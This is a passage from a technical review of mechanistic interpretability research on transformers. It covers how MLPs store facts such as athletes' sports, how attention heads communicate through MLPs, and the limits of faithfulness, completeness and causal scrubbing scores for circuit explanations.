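outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. One neuron per athlete would be easy to understand but wasteful, since a language model probably knows more facts than it has neurons. Nanda and colleagues chose the task because they expected the model to pack many facts into shared neurons.

### The first MLP as a second embedding

The table is much simpler for a single token. In Pythia, the attention and MLP of a block both read the block's input, so neither receives the other's output. MLP 0's only input is therefore the embedding of the current token, so its output for a given token is always the same. The Google DeepMind team treats MLP 0 as a second embedding, since one could run it once for every token in the vocabulary and store the results.

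In GPT-2 small, attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so MLP 0 receives the output of the layer 0 heads as well as the embeddings. It can act as an extended embedding only to the extent that those heads add little. This seems to hold on the year task, where Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 0 depended mainly on the token embeddings. Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption when they took names from the residual stream after MLP 0 to test the name mover heads.

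Ablating MLP 0 removes part of every token's embedding, which should hurt almost any task. The damage on the indirect-object task is therefore weak evidence about how the model identifies indirect objects. An account that treats MLP 0 as part of the embedding leaves out how the layer builds each entry, but loses no information about how tokens interact. The five MLPs that combine names are different, because they respond to pairs of tokens.

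### Two explanations that failed

The Google DeepMind team then tested two hypotheses about how MLPs 2 to 6 carry out the lookup. The first was that many neurons each compute an AND for some group of athletes and write out all the facts the model stores about them in one step. The second was that the early layers scramble names as a hash function does, giving each one a vector almost unrelated to any other name's, and later layers match these vectors to sports. Scrambling would remove the misleading resemblance between the vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith".

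| Hypothesis | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The five MLPs work in parallel | Cutting the paths between them did clear damage, especially from MLP 2 |
| One step | The same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, neurons' effects barely correlated between facts |
| One step | The neurons that feed the readout compute the AND themselves | The median neuron produced about 23% of it |
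| Hashing | Early layers contain no readable information about sport | A trained linear readout improved gradually from layer to layer |
| Hashing | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | MLP outputs were larger for known names |
| Hashing | MLPs break up the sum of the two name vectors | Most did, about 60% to 70% of the way |

The 23% comes from a measure of the interaction between first and last names, which is how far a neuron departs from adding up the evidence from each. The measure is the neuron's average value for Michael Jordan, minus its averages for other Michaels and for other Jordans, plus its average for people with neither name. For the AND neuron above, these four values are 1, 0, 0 and −1 before the ReLU, so the measure is $1-0-0-1=0$. After the ReLU they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the measure is 1, so this neuron creates the whole interaction itself. In Pythia, most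 of the interaction was already present in the neurons' inputs, which means earlier MLPs had computed it.

These results rule out both the simple one-step account and pure hashing. A mixed version could still be correct, in which early layers scramble names while also picking up some information about sport. The team considers this version plausible and very hard to disprove.

One neuron, neuron 6045 in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time. Mean-ablating it raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and zeroing it raised the loss to 0.559. So one neuron out of 50,000 has a noticeable effect, although zeroing it increases the loss more than three times as much as mean-ablating it. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

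### Is there a mechanism to lose?

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that the meaningful intermediate results they were looking for may not exist. Circuit analysis works by finding such results, for example "this name occurred before" or "the sum ends in 5". They exist because many inputs share a property that helps to determine the answer. In pure memorisation, inputs share no such property, so knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help to determine which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

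One can still describe any neuron by listing its activations, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each neuron is then a small table, and the layer's output is a sum of tables. This description is exact, but it is no simpler than the original list of athletes and sports. The team argues that no better description of the intermediate steps exists for a pure lookup.

The behaviour of the one-layer models that add modulo 59 also fits in a table, with 3,481 entries, but Yip and colleagues could replace that table with an integral. The table for 1,500 athletes and three sports takes at most $1{,}500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}400$ bits, or about 300 bytes. If the assignments are close to random, no rule can shorten it much. The table contains everything the five MLPs contribute to this task, although they have around 260 million weights, which also serve many other purposes.

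This is a good argument about rules, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to learn about the implementation. The five MLPs depend on one another and treat known names differently, and something must determine which facts interfere with which. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts without any retraining. Their construction is an explicit recipe for storing arbitrary facts in an MLP, but it doesn't show that training finds the same recipe, and they still describe how language models store facts as unclear.

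Few real tasks are pure memorisation. A surname's embedding alone predicts an athlete's sport better than chance, and the name's origin may also help. The Google DeepMind team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb, and we could expect to find meaningful intermediate results for the part of the task that uses those rules.

The 300 bytes describe only the facts that the researchers thought to test. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to tell whether the MLPs insert other facts too. They still recommend leaving these layers unexplained and studying how later layers use the results. This seems reasonable for facts about known people, but it would be a poor choice for an MLP that compares years, because the unexplained part there follows a rule.

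### Late MLPs and the names of capitals

MLPs may also contribute to recall at the end of the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", using 15 countries and 15 phrasings. Two heads, 9.8 and 10.0, attend to the country and copy it to the last position. (Head 10.0 is also a name mover in the indirect-object circuit.) Under the logit lens, "Paris" overtakes "France" at the last position after MLP 10.

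MLP 10's own output seems to have nothing to do with either word. Its cosine similarity is 0.048 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.034 with the capital's, and the logit lens gives both words a probability of about zero. To see how it could still change the answer, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output $m$ as

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer, and the numbers $w$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every prompt. A positive $w_h$ means that the MLP amplifies a head, and a negative one that it partly erases it. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these approximations changed the average logit of the capital by only 0.07, and the whole prediction by a KL divergence of 0.21.

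They conclude that MLP 9 makes the country stand out by amplifying head 9.8. But the coefficient is only 0.08, so the MLP adds only 8% to what that head wrote. Its coefficient for head 9.11 is −0.64, so it removes 64% of what that head wrote. Erasing competing signals therefore looks like the more important part of the mechanism.

In layer 10, within the plane that contains the country's and the capital's unembedding vectors, the fixed vector $b$ points almost exactly from the country to the capital (cosine similarity 0.946). Lv and colleagues describe this as applying a function "get_capital" to the country.

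That description overstates the late MLP's role. Since $b$ is the same for France and Italy, it can shift the prediction from countries towards capitals, but it can't link France to Paris. The stream must already be closer to "Paris" than to "Rome" before $b$ is added. This could be because "France" and "Paris" have similar unembedding vectors, or because earlier components have already written the capital. The stream before MLP 10 is almost as close to the capital (0.197) as to the country (0.213).

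The example also suggests that the 31.3% figure in the three-step account may understate what late MLPs do. Geva and colleagues credited an MLP with an extraction only if its output, read by itself, favoured the answer over every other token. MLP 10 would fail that test on these prompts even though it puts the capital ahead. Mean ablation over the same prompts would also miss most of MLP 10's contribution, because the average output still contains $b$.

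### Facts that heads can hold by themselves

Attention heads also store some associations. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads. Head 9.8 in GPT-2 small maps some countries to their capitals, even when it receives only the country's embedding.

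These associations are with single tokens, as one would expect. With its attention pattern fixed, a head adds up contributions from the tokens it attends to, and such a sum can't represent a table of full names, as the argument about Michael Duncan shows. A head could get around this by attending to "Jordan" more strongly after "Michael", but in Pythia the team could still recover the sport for most athletes after averaging out attention from layer 2 onwards.

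Explaining only the attention heads would therefore account for part of the recall of capitals. For athletes, it would show two layers of heads moving "Michael" to the "Jordan" token and head 16.20 moving "basketball" to the end of the prompt, but it would not show where "basketball" came from. As on the year task, a faithfulness test that left the MLPs running would not reveal this gap.

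## Attention heads that communicate through an MLP

In the athlete task, the early heads that copy "Michael" to the token "Jordan" affect head 16.20 mainly through the five MLPs that look up the sport. If such connections are common, an analysis that leaves the MLPs unexplained also misses some of the links between the heads it covers.

### Query, key and value composition

Let A be an attention head and B a head in a later layer. A adds a vector to the residual stream, and B can use it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues called query, key and value composition. Leaving aside scaling and normalisation, B's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, and what it copies from $j$ is $W_{OV}\, x_j$. A's output can be part of $x_i$ or of $x_j$:

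| Composition | Where A writes | What changes in B | Weight product | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Position $i$ | Where B attends from $i$ | $W_{QK}^\top W_{OV}^A$ | S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 |
| Key | Position $j$ | How strongly B attends to $j$ | $W_{QK} W_{OV}^A$ | Previous-token head 4.11 to the induction heads |
| Value | Position $j$ | What B copies from $j$ | $W_{OV} W_{OV}^A$ | Duplicate-token head 3.0 to S-inhibition head 7.9 |

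Query and key composition affect where B attends, while value composition affects only what information B moves. Adhikari says value composition creates a "virtual attention head", because the two heads together move information from the token that A attends to.

Each product in the table depends only on the weights, so one can compute it without running the model. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a composition score, which the forum post *formalizing composition* writes as

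$$C(A,B)=\frac{\lVert M_B M_A\rVert_F}{\lVert M_B\rVert_F\,\lVert M_A\rVert_F}.$$

Here $M_A$ is the matrix through which A writes, $M_B$ is the matrix through which B reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If A wrote in a single direction and B read from a single direction, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small should score about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.04$.

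### Direct channels between heads

The score works in toy models but is unreliable in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed it for pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact, but these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

Merullo and colleagues got much clearer results when they split each head's matrix into 64 components that add up to the original. Each component reads from one direction and writes in one direction. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average with name mover 9.9, far higher than the other 63. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two.

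To test these channels, they deleted single components from the weights and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, but for head 7.3 the deletion had little effect on its own.

This is good evidence that some heads communicate directly, even with MLPs between them. Merullo and colleagues recovered most of the indirect-object circuit from these scores without running the model. But the score uses only the heads' weights, so this search could find only direct connections. The deletion tests also change what the MLPs between the two heads receive, so the 7% to 14% could include effects that passed through an MLP.

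They found no such low-dimensional channel for key composition between previous-token heads and induction heads. This may be because some of the signal passes through MLPs, or because it is spread over more dimensions.

### A connection that depends on the input

Suppose head A writes a number $a$ in one direction of the residual stream, and another component writes a number $b$ in a second, perpendicular direction. An MLP neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and writes the result in a third direction, perpendicular to the first two. Head B's query reads only this third direction.

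| $a$ | $b$ | B's query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct weight product from A to B is zero, so their composition score is also zero. But when $b=1$, changing $a$ from 1 to 0 changes B's query from 1 to 0. Suppose B can attend to two positions, where the first has a score of four times the query and the second has a score of zero. B's attention to the first position then falls from 98% to 50%. When $b=0$, changing $a$ has no effect on B.

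Multiplying the weights along the longer route does not reliably fix the score. A's output enters the neuron with a weight of 1, and the neuron's output enters B's query with a weight of 1, so the product is 1. This is correct when $b=1$ and wrong when $b=0$, and we can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

The same problem arises for a whole MLP layer. If A's output changes by a small amount $\delta$, the stream that B reads changes by approximately

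$$\big(I + W_{out}\,G(x)\,W_{in}\big)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the direct route, and $G(x)$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of each neuron's function at its current input. The composition score includes only $I$. The second term depends on $x$, the whole content of the residual stream at that position, so it has no fixed value. With ReLU neurons, each slope is 0 or 1, and any change in which neurons are active gives A and B a different effective connection.

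Even the right slopes describe only small changes. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the neuron outputs 0.5 and its slope is 1, which predicts that removing $a$ will lower the output by 1. The output actually falls by 0.5, because it can't go below zero.

Averaging the slopes over many prompts would give a single number, but that number may not be useful. If $b=1$ on one prompt in ten, the average connection is 0.1, while the true connection is 1 on those prompts and 0 on the others.

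Transcoders offer a partial solution. *Circuit Insights* (2025) calculates the influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by a fixed product of weights. The fixed product shows whether a connection is possible, much like a composition score, and the activation shows whether the model is using it on this prompt. In the worked example, the fixed product from the neuron to B's query is 1, but explaining why the neuron is active still requires tracing its input back to both $a$ and $b$.

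### How path patching counts the route

Path patching would detect the connection in the worked example, but whether the MLP appears in the resulting circuit depends on the convention.

Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs between two heads, so they counted a path through an MLP as direct. In the worked example with $b=1$, setting $a$ to 0 would make the recomputed neuron output 0, which would change B's query. They would then draw an arrow from A to B without showing that it depends on an MLP.

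In the indirect-object circuit, such an arrow can combine many routes. A signal can pass through or around each MLP between the two heads, so with $k$ MLPs there are $2^k$ routes, only one of which avoids all of them:

| Connection | MLPs in between | Routes through at least one MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 to 9.9 | MLP 8 | 1 |
| 7.9 to 9.9 | MLPs 7 and 8 | 3 |
| 3.0 to 7.9 | MLPs 3 to 6 | 15 |
| 0.1 to 8.6 | MLPs 0 to 7 | 255 |

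These numbers don't show how much of the signal goes through the MLPs. The path-patching result would be the same whether all of it took the direct route or none of it did.

The evidence on the position signal is ambiguous in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs carrying an altered position signal. The logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the amount it dropped when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. The position information therefore comes from these earlier heads, but the test doesn't show whether an MLP changes its form before the S-inhibition heads read it. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how the induction heads provide a position signal.

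Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as a separate node. To find which components act through MLP 10, they patched the path from an earlier component through MLP 10 to the logits, along with the path that continues through MLP 11. Under this convention, the worked example would have no arrow from A to B, and the whole effect would be attributed to the route from A through the MLP to B.

This makes the MLP visible, but Hanna and colleagues traced routes through MLPs to the logits, not to a later head. The year task may not need a later head, because its MLPs act at the last position, while the athlete task's MLPs act at the surname.

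A circuit can include a connection from head A to an MLP and another from that MLP to head B even if A doesn't affect B through the MLP. Suppose one neuron in the MLP reads A's output and affects only the logits, while another reads the token embedding and affects B. An automated search would keep both connections. To find out whether A affects B through the MLP, researchers have to patch the two connections together as one path.

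### Splitting one effect into two parts

A small change to Wang and colleagues' procedure would show how much of one head's effect on another passes through MLPs. For example, the test could use S-inhibition head 7.9, the query of name mover 9.9, and two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated.

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head and MLP.
2. Run the first prompt again with head 7.9's output from the second prompt, and freeze all other heads and all MLPs at their original outputs. The change in head 9.9's query is the part that goes around the MLPs.
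3. Give the new output of head 7.9 only to MLPs 7 and 8, and recompute them. Head 9.9 still receives the original output of head 7.9 directly. The change in its query is the part that goes through the MLPs.
4. Combine the two changes. This is the total that Wang and colleagues measured.

If the researchers fix the normalisation factor at head 9.9's input, the two parts of the query change add up exactly to the total, because the residual stream is a sum. The same is true of head 9.9's attention scores if the keys also stay fixed. It isn't true of attention weights or the logit difference, because later steps are nonlinear. For those measures, it would be best to report all three numbers instead of subtracting one from another.

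The results for individual prompts matter as much as the average. An MLP might strengthen the signal on half the prompts and weaken it on the other half, so the average effect through the MLP is zero. In the worked example, sorting the prompts by $b$ would show exactly when A affects B.

The researchers could then recompute one MLP at a time to find which layer matters. They should also patch in both directions between the original prompt and the changed one. If both $a$ and $b$ are 0 on the changed prompt, restoring only $a$ leaves the neuron inactive, so patching only from the original prompt to the changed one would miss the connection.

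No one seems to have published this split for the indirect-object circuit. The closest result is from Makelov and colleagues, who found that swapping MLP 8's activations did not lower the logit difference. MLP 8 is the only MLP between the two S-inhibition heads in layer 8 (8.6 and 8.10) and the two name movers in layer 9, so the position signal from those S-inhibition heads probably reaches these name movers mostly directly. But the test measured MLP 8's total downstream effect, so opposing effects could have cancelled out.

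### Heads that activate particular neurons

Most studies of interactions between heads and MLPs cover only half of a head–MLP–head route. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined the first half, from a head to a neuron. Their method covers "next-token" neurons, whose output directions closely match the embedding of one token, such as "number". In GPT-2 Large, they selected the 40 strongest neurons in each of the last five layers and found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated each neuron most.

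For each prompt, they multiplied every earlier head's output by the neuron's input weights and called a head active if the product was more than two standard deviations above the average. Some heads were active only in particular contexts. One head activates an "as"-predicting neuron in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" receives input from one head when the text is about rankings ("peaked at number one") and from another when the text is about identification ("passport number").

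Neo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to describe when each head was active and to predict from that description whether it would be active on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Scores were also above a random baseline in smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. This is evidence that heads can act through specific neurons, but the descriptions predicted most heads' activity only slightly better than chance.

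The method also can't detect the kind of dependence in the worked example. It measures $a$, the head's contribution to the neuron's input, but doesn't test whether the neuron would be active without that contribution. The study used prompts chosen for high activation, so the neuron was already active on all of them. It also selected neurons for their direct effect on the output, so it doesn't show how often heads activate neurons that later heads use. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still cites this study for how attention and MLPs interact.

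*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) passes each head's contribution into the MLP to get a separate MLP signal for that head, then trains linear classifiers on these signals to identify relations between entities. The signals need careful interpretation. In the worked example, passing $a=1$ and $b=1$ through the neuron separately would produce 0 each time, but passing them together produces 1.

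### Tracing attention back to an MLP

Other methods start from head B and trace what made it attend to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which improves on a method from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings, then splits each output into the directions that head B can read. It removes the most important pieces one by one until B's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become connections in the circuit.

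On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 connections per prompt. Most connections used a single direction. In one example, head 8.6 sent a signal directly to name mover 9.9, which matches the channel that Merullo and colleagues found in the weights.

ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what made the MLP produce it, which Franco and colleagues list as a limitation. In the worked example, it would find the connection from the MLP to B but not the one from A to the MLP, so A would be missing from the circuit unless it also acted by another route. Counting the connections from MLPs to heads would give only an upper limit on how many could belong to head–MLP–head routes, because some of those MLPs may be responding only to the current token and not to an earlier head.

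Two other studies describe what heads match when they attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found low-dimensional parts of the query-key space for features such as semantic categories, and attributed attention scores to them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) split one head's scores on an example text into pairs of learned features and found that one pair was much stronger than the rest. These results help explain what B reads, but we also need to know which components wrote it.

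*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing the full route. Earlier attribution graphs, which trace how learned features affect one another, held attention patterns fixed, so they could show a head copying the output of an MLP feature but not an MLP feature changing where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues added this second effect by writing each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at each of the two positions.

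They also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and split the connections between features in neighbouring layers into three parts: attention, MLP and residual stream. Following these parts across several layers could in principle reveal routes from one head to another through an MLP. However, the MLP part is not linear, so a result may apply only to the prompt they computed it on.

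One of Kamath and colleagues' examples looks like such a route. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. Some heads attended to 1945 because of a "correct answer" feature there, which they tested by weakening the feature on 1945 and adding it to wrong options. The feature seemed to depend on information about 1945 at the same token and on information from the question, which earlier heads would have had to bring there. An MLP could have combined the two, much as the neuron combines $a$ and $b$. But the graph's error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the feature arose.

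None of these studies reports how many of a model's connections between heads run through MLPs, and no such count seems to exist elsewhere. The athlete task shows that these connections can be essential, but it is one task in one model.

The share could also differ between models that perform the same task. One conjecture, from a forum list of project ideas, is that GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, identifies indirect objects by composing MLPs. The list includes no experiment to support this. Heads would still have to move the names between positions, so the conjecture could mean that GPT-Neo's heads communicate mostly through MLPs. Running the split described above on both models would test this.

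## What faithfulness and causal scrubbing scores leave unexplained

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't directly measure how much computation the circuit misses. Even if the 26 heads for the indirect-object task keep 87% of the model's performance, they may leave out more or less than 13% of its computation. This is partly because of how researchers calculate the score and partly because of what they leave running during the test.

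### The formula and its range

Many recent papers normalise the score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance, for example as a logit difference. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

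Scores can fall outside this range because some components work against the right answer. Suppose the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, some heads add 5 and others subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5/3.5, or 143%, and one with only the harmful heads scores −43%. The indirect-object task involves both kinds of heads, since the negative name movers lower the right name's logit. A score above 100% means that the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference, so it isn't a sign of an especially good explanation.

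The choice of baseline also affects the score, as it did for the arithmetic neurons. The indirect-object score of 87% is 3.10 divided by 3.56, with no baseline subtracted. If the fully ablated model had a logit difference of −1, the normalised score would be 4.10/4.56, or 90%. With a baseline of +1, it would be 82%.

### Whatever keeps running counts as explained

The formula penalises a circuit for omitting a component only if the test ablates that component. If a head and an MLP are both essential and the circuit contains only the head, the circuit scores 100% when the test leaves the MLP running and 0% when the test ablates it.

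Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They then swapped in a different number along every path through most of the attention heads, while the MLPs still processed the output of the remaining heads. The score was 72.8% with only heads 9.1 and 8.8 intact, and 98.0% with eight of the 144 heads intact.

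Heads 9.1 and 8.8 also belong to the greater-than circuit, where they carry the start year and the MLPs make the comparison. The MLPs probably do similar work here. If so, the missing 2% measures what the other 136 heads contribute, and the 98% includes an unknown contribution from the MLPs.

### Errors that cancel

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that errors in opposite directions can then cancel. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 7 on one and 1 on the other. The model and the circuit both average 4, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is off by 3 on each prompt.

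To prevent this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the size of the error on each prompt first and then take the average:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|G(x) - C(x)|}{\mathbb{E}\,|G(x) - G(x')|}$$

where $x'$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. If the model's logit difference on $x'$ is 0, the circuit in the example scores $1 - 3/4$, or 25%.

Cancellation is sometimes useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to name the bigger of two animals. Some components will raise the probability of the more common word regardless of size. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal instead, the effect of these components averages out, and the score then reflects the information the model has about animals.

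Their stricter measure still allows errors to cancel within a prompt. If a circuit omits a head that adds 2 to the output and an MLP that subtracts 2, the output doesn't change. By this measure, neither component matters on the prompts tested, but the two might not cancel on other prompts.

A high score can also come from a very bad baseline. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.1, so it gives the right answer a probability of 90%. When all its activations are replaced with those from the replacement prompt, it gives a wrong answer high probability and its loss rises to 10. A circuit with a loss of 2 then scores $1 - 1.9/9.9$, or 81%, although it gives the right answer a probability of only 14%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest a different baseline for such cases, such as a model that gives every possible answer equal probability. With 100 possible answers, that model's loss is 4.6 and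 the circuit's score drops to 58%.

### Two circuits that do the same job

A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score on every prompt and still omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and answers correctly if either one works. $C_1$ alone has a faithfulness of 100%, but the model uses both.

They therefore added a requirement called completeness. If one removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform similarly. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

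$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\setminus$ means "without". In the example, take $C_1$ as the circuit and remove all of it. The circuit now has nothing left, while the full model still answers correctly with $C_2$.

The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets of heads, too many to test. Wang and colleagues found only small differences between the circuit and the model when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, such as the name movers. They also ran a greedy search, which built up subsets one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible. Removing the subsets it found left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The match with the faithfulness score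 is a coincidence. The subsets from the search mixed heads from several groups and were hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it is the better explanation if faithfulness is the only measure. It was less complete in tests that removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, although the greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

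Completeness tests of this kind can't detect a missing MLP, because the subsets contain only heads and every MLP runs in both the circuit and the full model. If an MLP compensates when the researchers remove some heads, it does so in both, and the difference stays small. The 3.09 difference therefore comes from attention heads that the circuit leaves out, though the MLPs may amplify or reduce their effect.

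Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own measure. If a model's answer is the majority vote of five identical components, any three of them can reproduce it, so an explanation that covers only three scores 100%.

Circuits can also contain parts that barely affect the score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that two published circuits approximated their models about as well after losing 20% of their connections.

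### How causal scrubbing works

Faithfulness measures whether a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test claims about what those components compute. Under this method, any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, so researchers can swap them and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

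As an invented example, take the hypothesis that on the year task an MLP at the last position responds only to whether the start year is in the second half of the century. The test would go as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a simplified diagram of the computation, and match each part of the diagram to a part of the model.
2. Pick a prompt, for example one with the start year 1760.
3. Wherever the hypothesis says that an activation doesn't matter, replace it with the activation from a random other prompt.
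4. Wherever the hypothesis says that an activation does matter, replace it with the activation from a prompt that should give the same value. The MLP's output can come from a prompt with 1790, but not from one with 1720.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and measure the model's loss.

If the hypothesis is correct, the loss should hardly change. In this example it would probably rise, because the MLP's output for 1790 would favour only the 1790s. The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

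$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

This has the same form as the faithfulness formula, and it can also be negative or exceed 100%.

Step 4 makes the method demanding. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain that path patching is the special case that omits it. Causal scrubbing can test a claim about what an MLP computes only if the hypothesis includes one. If the hypothesis is only that the MLP's output matters, causal scrubbing can't make any exchange at that point. The MLP then keeps its original input and output, so leaving it as a black box does not lower the score.

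### Induction heads in a model with no MLPs

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a model that checks whether parentheses balance, and to induction in a small language model. The language model was an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads, so unexplained MLPs can't be the cause of a low score on induction.

The researchers chose tokens after which induction tends to help, and the model's loss on these was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of the model's two induction heads with outputs from other texts. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase. The first hypothesis is the standard account of induction.

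| What the induction heads use, according to the hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, and the previous-token head for the keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns that ignore the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
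| Also the real outputs of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| The last three tokens, with three heads attending only to the current token for the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account recovered only 35% of the loss. Its three claims scored 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, and someone who saw only those scores would probably have thought much better of it. In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores, so modest errors in each part compound quickly.

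The 91% hypothesis in the table is a weaker explanation than the 86% one, because it gets its score by letting four heads run normally without saying what they do. The researchers preferred the 86% hypothesis because it makes a more specific claim, that three of these heads might as well attend only to the current token. A hypothesis that allowed no exchanges would recover 100% without explaining any of the model's computation.

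Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested similar hypotheses on a model of the same design. They included all tokens, not only those where induction is likely to help, and used the measure that prevents errors from cancelling across examples. Their scores were lower:

| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also the current and previous tokens, read through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
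| Also a window of three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also the token at the position attended to, in the keys | 73.5% |

To find what was still missing after the third step, they marked the tokens that the restricted model predicted worse than the original. Many were words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They propose that one of the two induction heads also attends to any earlier token that is the kind of word likely to be repeated, whether or not the current token matches anything. They call this simpler behavior parroting. The last row of the table adds the connections that parroting would require.

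About a quarter of the induction heads' effect remains unexplained in a model with 16 heads and no MLPs, even though induction is the best-understood mechanism in the field. So when a circuit of heads scores 75% in an ordinary model, the score alone doesn't show whether the missing quarter is due to the MLPs or to an overly simple account of the heads.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

A faithful circuit may also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and "entity binding" (remembering which object is in which box). They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 5% of its connections each time:

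| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, so the model probably handles the two tasks differently. But the circuit for the mixture of tasks does well on both, and someone who saw only its scores might conclude that the model has a single mechanism for them. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

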